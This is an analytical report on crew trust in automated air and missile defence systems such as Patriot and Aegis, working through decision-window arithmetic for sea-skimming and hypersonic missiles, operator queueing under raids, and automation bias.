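# Human-machine trust in air and missile defence when decision time is short

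## How an air defence engagement works and where people decide

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones in flight, working out which are hostile, and shooting those down before they reach what the defender is protecting. Crews cannot do all of this by hand, because a radar produces more echoes than people can plot and only a computer can work out in time where an interceptor should meet its target. The crew's remaining work is mostly to judge whether a target is hostile and whether to fire. Human-machine trust here means how far the crew believes the machine's output on those two questions, and how far it acts on that output when it has only seconds to check.

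The examples here are Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted system for defending airfields, cities and troops, and Aegis, the combat system aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on AI in weapons by the campaign group ARI, includes both among the systems that have had autonomous functions for decades and can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions.

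### One engagement, step by step

Engagements follow much the same sequence on land and at sea. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School report, divides that sequence into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and assess the kill.

Sensing starts when a radar picks up an echo. As further echoes fit the same moving object, software joins them into a track, the system's running estimate of that object's position, speed and identity. People do very little at this point. In *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, White quotes a corporal at a battery in the Gulf region who says the radar detects, classifies and tracks objects, and later guides the missile. Aboard ship, a tracking supervisor oversees the sailors who keep the tracks accurate. Kahn, Probasco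 and Kinoshita explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis can also delete tracks that fit preset criteria for false ones, such as echoes from weather.

The next step is identification, which means labelling the track as friend, unknown or hostile. In a Patriot battery this happens in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter staffed by a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. A warship spreads the job over more people in its combat information centre, where all the sensor data arrives. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older course text for junior officers, lists roles including an identification operator and an electronic warfare supervisor, who works out where foreign radar signals are coming from. On both systems the crew can label tracks itself or switch on software that does it by rule.

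When several hostile tracks are on the screen, somebody has to decide which is the most dangerous and which interceptor goes to which target. These tasks are called threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Software can already rank the threats on both systems. Assignment is difficult because neighbouring units may pick the same target. Phillips, in an older Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory article on naval battle groups, calls this unacceptable because it wastes ammunition and leaves the group less able to engage anything else. Patriot units face a similar problem, with six firing batteries in a normal battalion according to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-15-1* (2016), an online copy of a 1987 field manual.

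In the Patriot station, the tactical control officer then authorises the shot and an enlisted operator launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019). On a ship, the captain normally gives the tactical action officer authority to release weapons, so that officer usually makes the decision. A weapons coordinator passes the order to the missile or gun team. The person with final authority can also be far from the console. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, notes that the Air Force had kept the final say over Patriot shots since 2003. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and is critical of how the Army has used it.

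The last step is to find out whether the interceptor hit. If it missed and there is time, the whole sequence runs again. According to Cruz and colleagues, the system may record a miss as a kill, or the assessment may take so long that a second shot comes too late.

Detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight each use up part of the time before the threat arrives. The decision window is the time left for a person to decide. A lieutenant whom White interviewed said it can be as short as 30 seconds for a Patriot crew.

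### What the crew goes on

Most of the judgement in those seconds is about identity, and the best-known cue is identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may have failed or carry the wrong code, or the defender's own equipment may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that makes the same point. It advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

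The other cues have similar gaps:

- Speed separates a ballistic missile from an aircraft easily enough. It does not separate an airliner from a subsonic cruise missile, since both fly at roughly 800 to 900 kilometres an hour.
- A low approach looks like an attack, and also like a landing. Whether a track is climbing or descending tells the crew more, provided that the crew reads the display correctly.
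- A course straight towards the defended site is what an attacker flies. Friendly aircraft returning to that site fly it too.
- Planners set aside flight corridors for airliners and friendly aircraft. Pilots stray out of them in bad weather or in an emergency, and nothing stops an attacker from flying down one.
- Radar and radio emissions can reveal a type of aircraft, but a pilot can switch the transmitters off, and both sides in a war may own the same type.
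- A tactical data link carries other units' tracks and labels to the crew. The lieutenant in White's article called this shared picture vital. It also spreads mistakes: if one unit labels a track wrongly, every unit on the link may receive the wrong label.

Crews therefore combine cues, but this helps less than one might hope because the cues are not independent. A single electrical failure in a friendly jet, for example, can produce four suspicious signs. The jet gives no IFF reply and does not answer the radio, and its pilot takes the shortest way home, which lies outside the corridor and points straight at the base.

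### Two opposite errors

A crew can err by letting a real missile through or by firing on a harmless aircraft, either an airliner or one from its own side. Soldiers call firing on their own side fratricide. Patriot and Aegis crews have both fired on harmless aircraft.

The first error can occur without any bad judgement by an operator. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents with software causes, describes how a Patriot computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not believe crews would leave the computer on for so long without a restart.

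With the same information, a crew can reduce one of the two errors only by making more of the other. If it demands more evidence before it calls a track hostile, it will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but let more missiles through. Better sensors or more time to look can reduce both errors.

How serious the second error becomes depends heavily on what is in the sky. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, citing a Defense Science Board review of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reports nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. As an illustration, an identification rule that caught all nine missiles and mislabelled one sortie in a thousand as hostile would produce 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones. Its "hostile" label would be right in only 9 cases out of 50, or 18 per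 cent, even though the rule is 99.9 per cent accurate on aircraft. A crew that knows the accuracy figure but does not account for the number of aircraft will believe the label far too readily.

### Who fires, and by what rules

Both systems let the crew choose how much to hand over. Kahn and colleagues compare the settings, and they match closely:

| What the person still does | Patriot | Aegis |
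|---|---|---|
| Labels each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Oversees labels that software assigns | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Fires at targets that software has picked out | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Stops a shot that software has begun | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The third row is management by consent, in which nothing launches without a person's approval. The fourth is management by exception, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley adds that a Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight. The distinction is weaker in practice because consent can become a reflex. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, a fully automatic one.

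None of this required artificial intelligence in the current sense. Patriot has had an automatic mode since the Army fielded it in 1984. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in air full of other traffic. Hawley called its fixed rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, which the crew had to resolve.

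With machine learning, engineers do not write the identification rule. They give the software examples, and it fits a rule to them. Cruz and colleagues stated in 2021 that air and missile defence was done without machine learning. Rahman (2025) treats AI-driven systems for ballistic missile defence as a break with traditional automated ones. A fixed rule fails on cases that nobody wrote into it, and an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible. A learned rule fails where its examples were too few or misleading, and the cause may be hard to trace. For example, Cruz and colleagues describe how an enemy could send small swarms of harmless drones until the software learned to class such swarms as harmless, and then send an armed one.

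Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, go further and call AI systems non-deterministic and adaptive by nature. That claim is too general, because engineers can freeze a trained model before they field it, and a frozen model can give the same answer to the same input every time. It is still difficult to predict the model's answer to an input unlike anything in its training, and war produces many such inputs.

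### Trust and the words around it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so a Patriot assistant who believes that the software rarely mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile trusts it even when nothing is in the air.

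Reliance means acting on the system's output, and it can differ from trust. After the second friendly aircraft fell to a Patriot in 2003, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A crew that trusted the system completely still could not have relied on it to shoot. Conversely, an officer who doubts a "hostile" label but has 30 seconds and no better information may fire anyway. Inferring a crew's trust from its actions will therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.

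Calibrated trust matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, likewise holds that the right level of trust varies with context. In his account of Patriot, Hawley judged the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, yet he accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too quick for direct human control. A well-calibrated crew would therefore rely heavily on the machine against ballistic missiles and be wary of relying on it against aircraft.

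Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, when other available information would have shown the error. Kahn and colleagues find the first form, an error of commission, in some of the Patriot incidents of 2003. In those cases the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an engagement of a wrongly identified track. The second form, an error of omission, would occur if Aegis deleted a slow drone as weather clutter and nobody followed up a lookout's report of it. A crew that had no means of knowing better was misinformed rather than biased, and that problem needs a different remedy.

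In 2021 a project at the Naval Postgraduate School tried to combine these elements for AI-enabled air and missile defence. Its contribution on trust came from a thesis by Major Peh Ming Hui of the Singapore Army, *Strategy to Improve the Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that it is a mistake to look only at the operator and the machine. Peh's framework starts with the surroundings, including military culture, weather, terrain and the enemy's targets. It then covers the attributes of the operator and of the decision aid, meaning software that identifies or ranks threats or recommends a response but leaves the decision to a person. Finally, it covers the dynamics between the operator and the aid. Peh's list of threat scenarios is also unusually broad. It includes single missiles, mass attacks and hypersonic weapons, along with three scenarios that involve no new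 weapon: an aid whose recommendation conflicts with the crew's procedures, too little trust in the aid, and too much trust in it.

The thesis set out to build scenarios, describe trust, study its factors and propose a strategy. It did not aim to measure crews at work, so the framework shows where to look for causes but not how much each one matters. A companion case from the same project shows how this is useful. Cruz and colleagues imagined an intercontinental missile heading for the United States, with an aid and a crew that disagree about the response, and traced how the defence might fail. The aid could deliver its recommendation late, the crew could miss the moment to decide, or the written procedures could be out of date.

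Johnson and colleagues, who led the project, concluded that the level of automation should change with the situation. Operators can weigh their options when they have time, but the researchers wrote that an effective defence may need a more automated mode when time is very short.

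## How speed, height and manoeuvre shorten the decision window

How much automation a crew needs depends partly on how many seconds it has to decide. Simple subtraction gives this decision window for a single threat.

### The subtraction

Suppose a missile flies straight at a radar and a launcher that stand side by side. The radar first detects it at range Rd. The crew wants to hit it no closer than Rk, since wreckage from a missile destroyed overhead can still do damage. At speed vt, the missile covers the distance between those two points in (Rd − Rk)/vt seconds. The interceptor, at speed vi, needs Rk/vi seconds to reach the meeting point, so it has to leave that much earlier. The system also uses up d seconds of its own, while the radar gathers enough echoes to form a track, the computer works out where to aim and the launcher fires. The window T is therefore:

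T = (Rd − Rk)/vt − Rk/vi − d

T ends at the last moment when a decision to fire is still useful. If T is negative, even a fully automatic launch would be too late for an intercept at Rk, because the formula already allows no time for a person to decide.

The formula favours the defender in some ways by assuming that the crew starts thinking at the instant of detection, that the missile flies directly towards the battery and that no other missile needs attention at the same time.

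### Low flight hides a missile behind the horizon

Against a low-flying missile, the defender usually has the least control over Rd. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a missile close to the sea stays out of view until it is near. From a height of h metres, the geometric horizon lies about 3.57 × √h kilometres away. The lower atmosphere normally bends radar waves slightly downwards, which stretches the figure to about 4.12 × √h. The missile's own height extends the range in the same way, so the two distances add up:

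radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in metres

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The missile comes over the horizon at about 27.6 kilometres. Suppose also that the closest acceptable intercept is at 5 kilometres, the interceptor flies at 1 kilometre per second and the system delay is 10 seconds. All of these values are invented but plausible.

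| | Subsonic missile, 0.27 km/s | Supersonic missile, 1.02 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 27.6 km to 5 km | 84 s | 22 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Less the system delay | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 69 s | 7 s |

The second missile is not quite four times as fast as the first, but it leaves the crew only about a tenth of the time to decide, because the interceptor and the system use 15 seconds in both cases. The crew has about 69 of the 84 seconds left with the first missile and about 7 of the 22 with the second. At about 1.5 kilometres per second, the crew has no time left to decide. A Patriot lieutenant told White that crews may have as little as half a minute, which would fall between the two columns.

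In the same example, raising the radar lengthens the decision window far more than speeding up the interceptor or the system. Doubling the interceptor's speed gives the crew only 2.5 more seconds, and halving the system delay gives them 5. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile at about 235 kilometres, which would lengthen the window against the supersonic version from 7 seconds to three and a half minutes. This assumes the aircraft can send the ship a track good enough to fire on, and the transmission adds a little to d.

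A crew would also like time for a second shot. Suppose the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, and the second takes another 5 to fly out. The subsonic missile covers 2.7 kilometres in those 10 seconds, so the first intercept must happen at 7.7 kilometres, and the window, T, drops from 69 seconds to 56. The supersonic missile covers 10.2 kilometres, so the first intercept would have to happen at about 15 kilometres. T would then be minus 13 seconds, so the crew gets only one attempt and has 7 seconds to decide on it.

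### What "hypersonic" means

Hypersonic means faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound, which is roughly 1.5 to 1.7 kilometres per second depending on altitude. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) points out that speed alone is a poor definition, because any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres reaches Mach 5. In practice the word usually refers to weapons that can steer while flying a long way through the atmosphere at such speeds.

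Hypersonic missiles are either glide vehicles or cruise missiles. A glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates, falls back into the upper atmosphere, levels out and glides without an engine until it dives on its target. A hypersonic cruise missile also starts on a rocket but then runs on a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it at supersonic speed. The cruise missile can hold its speed while the glider steadily slows, but it is not generally the faster of the two. Wright and Tracy put the limit for scramjets burning ordinary hydrocarbon fuel at about Mach 8 to 10, and they quote a Pentagon official who expected Mach 7 in practice. Russia's ship-launched Tsirkon reportedly flies at Mach 6 to 8 over 400 to 1,000 kilometres.

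Both kinds fly far higher than a sea-skimmer. In Wright and Tracy's calculations, a glider levels out at about 28 kilometres if it flies at Mach 5 and about 38 kilometres at Mach 10. China reportedly flew a test cruise missile, the Xingkong-2, at 29 to 30 kilometres. Because these weapons fly so high, they come over a radar's horizon much farther away. For the same 20-metre radar, a glider at 40 kilometres does so at about 840 kilometres, about thirty times as far away as the sea-skimmer in the example. At 2 kilometres per second, it is then 7 minutes away.

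Real radars may fall short of that geometric limit because hills block the beam, ground echoes clutter its lowest part, and a distant object may return too weak a signal. Wright and Tracy expect ground radars to detect such gliders at "about 400 km or longer". At 400 kilometres, the same glider is 200 seconds away.

Radar can detect a ballistic missile earlier than a low-gliding weapon because the missile climbs much higher. On its most efficient path, a short-range missile peaks at about a quarter of its range, so one fired from 1,000 kilometres away reaches about 250 kilometres. At that height it would be above the horizon of a radar about 2,000 kilometres away, twice the distance to its target. A sufficiently powerful radar at the target could therefore detect it soon after launch. A hypersonic weapon that glides low stays below the horizon for longer, and this is the first way hypersonic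 weapons actually shorten the decision window.

### Do hypersonics cut the window "from minutes to mere seconds"?

That wording comes from *Rebalancing Hypersonic Advantage* (Binsanqoor, 2025), an essay that argues for AI in air defence. Binsanqoor is an employee of EDGE, an Emirati defence company. Similar claims are common. In *Progress in Hypersonics Missiles and Space Defense*, Slofer calculates that a Mach 8 missile fired from 200 miles would reach an aircraft carrier in just under two minutes, and concludes that this virtually eliminates the crew's reaction time.

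Published flight times are minutes long. The Congressional Budget Office's 2023 study, *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, gives roughly 15 to 30 minutes for the American designs to hit targets thousands of kilometres away. Binsanqoor's own figure is about five minutes for a flight of 500 kilometres. But even a five-minute flight could leave a decision window of seconds if the defender noticed the missile late enough, so the claim has to be tested with the formula.

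The next table is also illustrative. It uses an interceptor speed of 1.8 kilometres per second, Wright and Tracy's estimate for the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE. The closest acceptable intercept is 20 kilometres and the system delay stays at 10 seconds. The table keeps the glider's speed constant, although a real glider would slow down, giving the crew a little longer.

| Range at which the defender first has a track | Window at 2 km/s (between Mach 6 and 7) | Window at 3 km/s (about Mach 10) |
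|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 7 min 49 s | 5 min 6 s |
| 840 km | 6 min 29 s | 4 min 12 s |
| 400 km | 2 min 49 s | 1 min 46 s |
| 100 km | 19 s | 6 s |

With detection at 400 kilometres, the crew has a couple of minutes. "Mere seconds" is right only in the bottom row, where the radar does not detect the glider until it is 100 kilometres away. This could happen if the radar is searching in the wrong direction, has lost power or has a short range. The claim therefore depends on late detection, a condition its proponents rarely state. By the same arithmetic, Slofer's missile would leave the carrier about a minute and a half if the ship detected it at launch. That is little time, but it is about thirteen times the window that the Mach 3 sea-skimmer left in the earlier example. Of the cases worked here, that sea-skimmer, which is not hypersonic, comes closest to leaving "mere seconds".

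Whether hypersonic weapons shorten the window also depends on what they replace. A hypersonic glider arrives in minutes rather than the hours an aircraft or subsonic cruise missile takes, but it is no faster than a ballistic missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. An ordinary intercontinental ballistic missile covers 10,000 kilometres in about 35 minutes, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026).

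The most detailed public comparison is a computer model in Tracy and Wright's *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021). They calculated the flights of a glider and a ballistic warhead over intercontinental distances, each with a mass of 1,000 kilograms and launched on the same rocket. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. Its lift-to-drag ratio, which determines how quickly a glider loses speed, came from test data analysed in Acton's *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015).

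A glider that started its glide at 6 kilometres per second had lost half its speed to drag after 6,000 kilometres. It arrived somewhat earlier than a warhead on the usual high arc, because the arc is a longer path, but later than a warhead on a depressed trajectory, a flatter ballistic path that trades efficiency for a shorter flight. In a later paper, Wright and Tracy found a similar pattern at shorter ranges. Over 1,000 kilometres, a glider that begins its final dive at Mach 5 takes 20 per cent longer than a steerable ballistic warhead on a fairly flat path. Over 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres, it takes about 30 per cent longer.

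Tracy and Wright conclude that hypersonic weapons are unlikely to reduce a defender's response time meaningfully. Tracy worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the paper is openly polemical about the Pentagon's motives. But the flight-time result is based on ordinary mechanics, and the Congressional Research Service agrees with the paper's main point about speed. A better glider than the HTV-2 would narrow the gap.

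The conclusion about response time is less secure because it assumes that satellites warn the defender early. That is a fair assumption for a government in Washington or Moscow with half an hour's notice of an intercontinental strike, but a battery that depends on its own radar gets less warning. Sayler (2024), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, another report for Congress, warns that late detection by ground radar leaves less time to decide and intercept, and may permit only one interception attempt.

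A weapon's route can also reduce warning time, whatever its speed. The Congressional Research Service describes a reported Chinese test in which a rocket carried a glider into orbit before the glider descended towards its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the early-warning sensors that watch the north.

### Manoeuvre keeps the target uncertain

All the decision windows so far assume that the crew knows the missile is heading for the place it defends. That assumption is reasonable for a ballistic missile once the rocket has burned out, because the missile's speed and direction then determine the rest of its path. It is not reasonable for a glider. The Congressional Research Service expects the United States to detect a glider's launch, as it would any other, but not to predict its flight path.

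In the formula, manoeuvre has much the same effect as late detection. If the radar picks up the glider at 400 kilometres but the crew can tell only at 150 kilometres that it is heading for their site, the window has to be calculated from 150 kilometres. At 2 kilometres per second, it drops from 2 minutes 49 seconds to about 44 seconds. The crew will have had the track on its screen for two minutes by then, and can use that time for some preparation, including identity checks. But during those two minutes it may be unwilling to use up an interceptor on a weapon that could be heading for an airfield elsewhere.

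Wright and Tracy calculate that a glider travelling at 4 kilometres per second needs a sideways speed of about 1.7 kilometres per second, itself hypersonic, to turn just 25 degrees. To reach that sideways speed, the glider must bank and descend into denser air, which increases drag. Manoeuvring to confuse the defender therefore reduces the glider's speed and range, and the slower weapon may be easier to hit. Even so, a manoeuvring weapon can shift its aim point by hundreds of kilometres, while a Patriot-type battery defends an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius, so a modest turn is enough to leave the crews of several batteries unsure which battery is under attack.

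Manoeuvre also limits where an interceptor can intercept its target. To hit a swerving target reliably, an interceptor needs two to three times the target's sideways acceleration. In air of a given density, the sideways acceleration a vehicle can achieve grows with the square of its speed. Using estimates for the PAC-3 MSE and an HTV-2-like glider, Wright and Tracy calculated that the interceptor has to be about as fast as its target. They estimate the MSE's speed at Mach 6. It should therefore cope with a glider that starts its dive at up to about Mach 10, because thick air slows the glider below Mach 6 on the way down, but it could not be relied on against one that starts faster.

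So the Patriot crew's chance comes in the final dive, and longer-range systems offer little help before then. The American interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot operate below about 100 kilometres because heat blinds their infrared sensors. THAAD, a US Army system for the upper atmosphere, has the same problem below about 40 kilometres, and most regional gliders fly lower than that. However, Sayler quotes Acton as saying that THAAD "could very plausibly be adapted" to the job, though each battery would protect only a small area. Wright and Tracy's altitude limit applies to the current system, so both can be right, but crews on duty now have only that version.

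The United States has ordered a purpose-built weapon, the Glide Phase Interceptor, which would attack during the glide and so allow an earlier shot. In April 2026 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency gave the contractor, Northrop Grumman, another $475 million to speed it up. Earlier funding cuts had delayed delivery by about three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosts Funds for Hypersonic Interceptor to $1.3 Billion* (2026).

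### What satellites could give back

A satellite views a glider from above, so the horizon that hides the glider from a ground radar hardly limits it. Satellite tracking therefore increases Rd in the formula. For a glider moving at 2 kilometres per second, every extra 100 kilometres of tracking adds 50 seconds. Increasing Rd from 400 to 1,000 kilometres would give the crew five more minutes, minus the time the data takes to reach them.

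American satellites have detected missile launches by their heat since the 1970s, and a glider's rocket is as bright as a ballistic missile's. Following the glider after the rocket burns out is harder. Friction with the air heats the glider's skin to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius, and Tracy and Wright calculated that the older satellites could use that heat to follow a glider starting at 6 kilometres per second for about the first 19 minutes, or roughly three quarters of its maximum range. They found that a newer system, SBIRS, could follow almost all of the glide.

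US defence officials have been much less optimistic. Sayler reports their view that existing sensors on the ground and in space are insufficient, and quotes Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, as saying that hypersonic targets are "10 to 20 times dimmer" than those the United States normally tracks from geostationary orbit. Part of the disagreement is about whether the satellite only has to detect a warm object or also has to locate it precisely enough to aim at, which is harder. For a system like SBIRS, Tracy and Wright rely on an older physics study that put the position error below 300 metres. That is accurate enough to point a radar, but much too coarse for an interceptor that has to hit its target directly.

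Satellite detection also depends on the type of glider. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider becomes too dim for the older satellites once it slows below 3.5 kilometres per second, and too dim for SBIRS below 1.6. Their encouraging result applies to intercontinental weapons. A regional glider of the sort a Patriot crew would face, travelling at 2 or 3 kilometres per second, would be too dim for the older satellites throughout its flight and close to the limit for SBIRS. After fading from view, the glider could still travel up to 400 kilometres forward or 200 to the side, so it might land anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

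The Pentagon is responding with more satellites in lower orbits. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2024) describes a design in which satellites with a wide field of view find the missile and pass it to a more precise sensor called HBTSS, which could provide data good enough to aim a ground-based interceptor. A third group in medium orbit would add coverage at low latitudes. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) still listed the tracking satellites, and the communications satellites that would relay their data, as under development. The service's May 2026 primer also listed the defences meant to track and engage gliders as under development, now including Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the whole United States, and noted that experts disagree about cost and feasibility. A crew in 2026 therefore should not count on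 the extra minutes these satellites could provide.

Even a perfect satellite track would only tell the crew earlier where the glider is, not where it will turn next. Each second of delay in moving the data through the command system also shortens T by a second, and some analysts whom Sayler cites doubt that the American system could move the data fast enough to be useful.

### So-called hypersonic missiles in combat

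According to Bugos (2022), in *U.S. Rushes Hypersonic Development*, Russia became the first country to use a new weapon of this class in war when it fired Kinzhal missiles at two places in Ukraine in March 2022. The Kinzhal reportedly reaches Mach 10 and has a range of up to about 1,500 kilometres. It is an air-launched ballistic missile that steers with fins as it descends, and Wright and Tracy do not count it as a glider.

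In May 2023, Ukraine's air force announced that a Patriot battery had shot down a Kinzhal missile over Kyiv, and the US Defense Department confirmed it. The interception shows that a missile labelled hypersonic can be stopped. It is also consistent with the calculation that a Patriot can hit a steerable weapon once thick air has slowed it enough. It is weak evidence about gliders because, unlike a Kinzhal on a ballistic path, a glider spends half its flight low in the atmosphere, where ground radars detect it late and nobody can be sure of its target.

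The same caution applies in the Middle East, where Iran calls its Fattah missile hypersonic. The Fattah is a ballistic missile with a steerable warhead, so an interception or a miss is better evidence about defence against such warheads than about defence against gliders. Wartime totals need care in any case, because attacker and defender both have reasons to skew them and a defence system can record a miss as a kill, as Cruz and colleagues warned. A hit rate also doesn't show how many seconds the crew had, or whether a person or the software started the launch.

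## How simultaneous threats use up the time

The decision windows given so far are for a single missile. When ten arrive together, their windows overlap, and the same few people have to work through all ten. A crew can then run out of time even against slow missiles.

### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly delays build up when tracks must wait for a single operator. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, applies the theory to radar and sonar contacts that the defender loses if nobody classifies them in time.

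Suppose a new track appears every 20 seconds on average and takes about 15 seconds of the operator's attention. The operator is then busy 75 per cent of the time, which sounds manageable. But the tracks arrive unevenly, so some appear while the operator is still busy and have to wait. If a is the average gap between tracks and s is the average attention each one takes, then in the standard model:

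average time to clear a track = s × a / (a − s)

If, on average, a track needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention and a new one arrives every 20 seconds, the average time to clear a track is 60 seconds, of which 45 are spent waiting. The operator has 5 seconds to spare per track, and the clearing time rises as that spare time shrinks. If each track needs 18 seconds of attention, the spare time falls to 2 seconds and the average clearing time triples to 180 seconds. If each needs 5 seconds, the average clearing time is under 7 seconds.

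The next table compares these results with the 69 seconds that the subsonic sea-skimmer left in the earlier example.

| Attention per track | Operator busy | Average time to clear a track | Tracks that take over 69 s | Tracks lost if the operator drops each one at 69 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 25% | 7 s | almost none | almost none |
| 15 s | 75% | 60 s | 32% | 10% |
| 18 s | 90% | 180 s | 68% | 18% |

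The last column uses Bocquet's formula for tracks that drop out when their time is up. Its values are much lower than those in the column beside it because an operator who finishes every judgement, even the late ones, delays all the tracks still waiting.

Some of the model's assumptions make the delays look too long. One is that attention times vary widely, with many very short ones and a few very long ones. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) makes the same assumption about people supervising self-driving cars, but acknowledges that it can be unrealistic because attending to a car rarely takes zero time. If every track needed exactly 15 seconds of attention, the average time to clear one would fall from 60 seconds to 37.5. If every track needed exactly 18 seconds, the average would be 99 seconds, which is still too long.

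The model also assumes that the operator handles tracks in order of arrival. In an early model by Barrer (1957), in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks*, written at a US weapons evaluation group, the clerk picks the next customer at random. A sensible crew would instead take the most urgent track first, though the rest would then wait longer. The operator's speed may also change with the load, as in a model by Savla and Frazzoli described in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019).

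Finally, the model has only one operator. A second one who could take any waiting track would cut the average from 60 seconds to about 17. A second operator helps with labelling tracks, but less with approving shots. If one officer must approve each shot, as the tactical action officer usually does on an American warship, more people at the identification consoles will not shorten that officer's queue.

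### Raids arrive in bursts

Bocquet's formula for lost tracks holds only if two tracks almost never arrive at the same moment, but an attacker can time a raid so that many arrive together.

Suppose ten missiles appear at once, each with a 69-second window, and one operator needs 15 seconds to judge each. The operator finishes the fourth after 60 seconds and would finish the fifth after 75, so six of the ten are not judged in time. With a second operator, the crew could judge eight. At 5 seconds per track, one operator could judge all ten in 50 seconds. At 15 seconds per track, all ten amount to 150 seconds of work, which is only about 4 per cent of an hour if nothing else happens in it. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether a crew can cope with a raid.

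Recent raids have been far larger than ten missiles, though they also lasted for hours:

| Raid | Duration | Drones | Cruise missiles | Other missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, night of 23–24 March 2026 | overnight, to 09:00 | 392 | 23 | 11, some of them ballistic |
| Ukraine, 24 March 2026 | 09:00 to 18:00 | 556 | none reported | none reported |
| Ukraine, 19–20 November 2026 | 18:00 to after 10:30 | 404 | 84 | up to 20 ballistic |
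| United Arab Emirates, 28 February to 1 March 2026 | at most 26 hours | 209 | not given | 137 ballistic |

All these figures come from the defenders. The Ukrainian air force's March counts appear in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026) and Euromaidan Press' *Russia fires 426 missiles and drones at Ukraine overnight* (2026), and its November counts appear in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 79 Kh-101 and Kalibr cruise missiles*. The Emirati figures are from Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 137 missiles, 209 drones* (2026). Official counts of the same day can differ. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gave 999 drones for 24 March in *Largest aerial attack recorded in a single day*, while the air force gave 948.

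A large number of drones does not prove that anybody was overloaded. The 556 drones of 24 March came at about one a minute across the whole country. If they had arrived at random intervals and each had needed 15 seconds of attention, a single operator could in theory have looked at all of them and been busy only about a quarter of the time.

The real task was harder than this suggests, for two reasons. Drones are slow, so they accumulate on the screen. If one is launched every minute and each flies for two hours, about 120 are in the air at any time, and the crew has to recheck many of them whenever they turn. Drones also concentrate on particular places. The ministry counted about 250 in Kyiv Oblast alone.

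The attack on the Emirates shows how unevenly missiles can arrive over a longer campaign. By 31 March the country had counted 433 ballistic missiles, according to Janes (2026), an average of 13 or 14 a day. Nearly a third of them arrived in roughly the first 26 hours.

### Which launcher fires at which threat

After judging which tracks are hostile, the crew or its software has to assign launchers to them. If any of 4 launchers can engage any of 10 threats, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign one launcher to each threat. A person who considered one option every second would need about 12 days to get through them. With 20 threats, there are about a trillion options.

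*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) calls the general problem NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits the proof to Lloyd and Witsenhausen.

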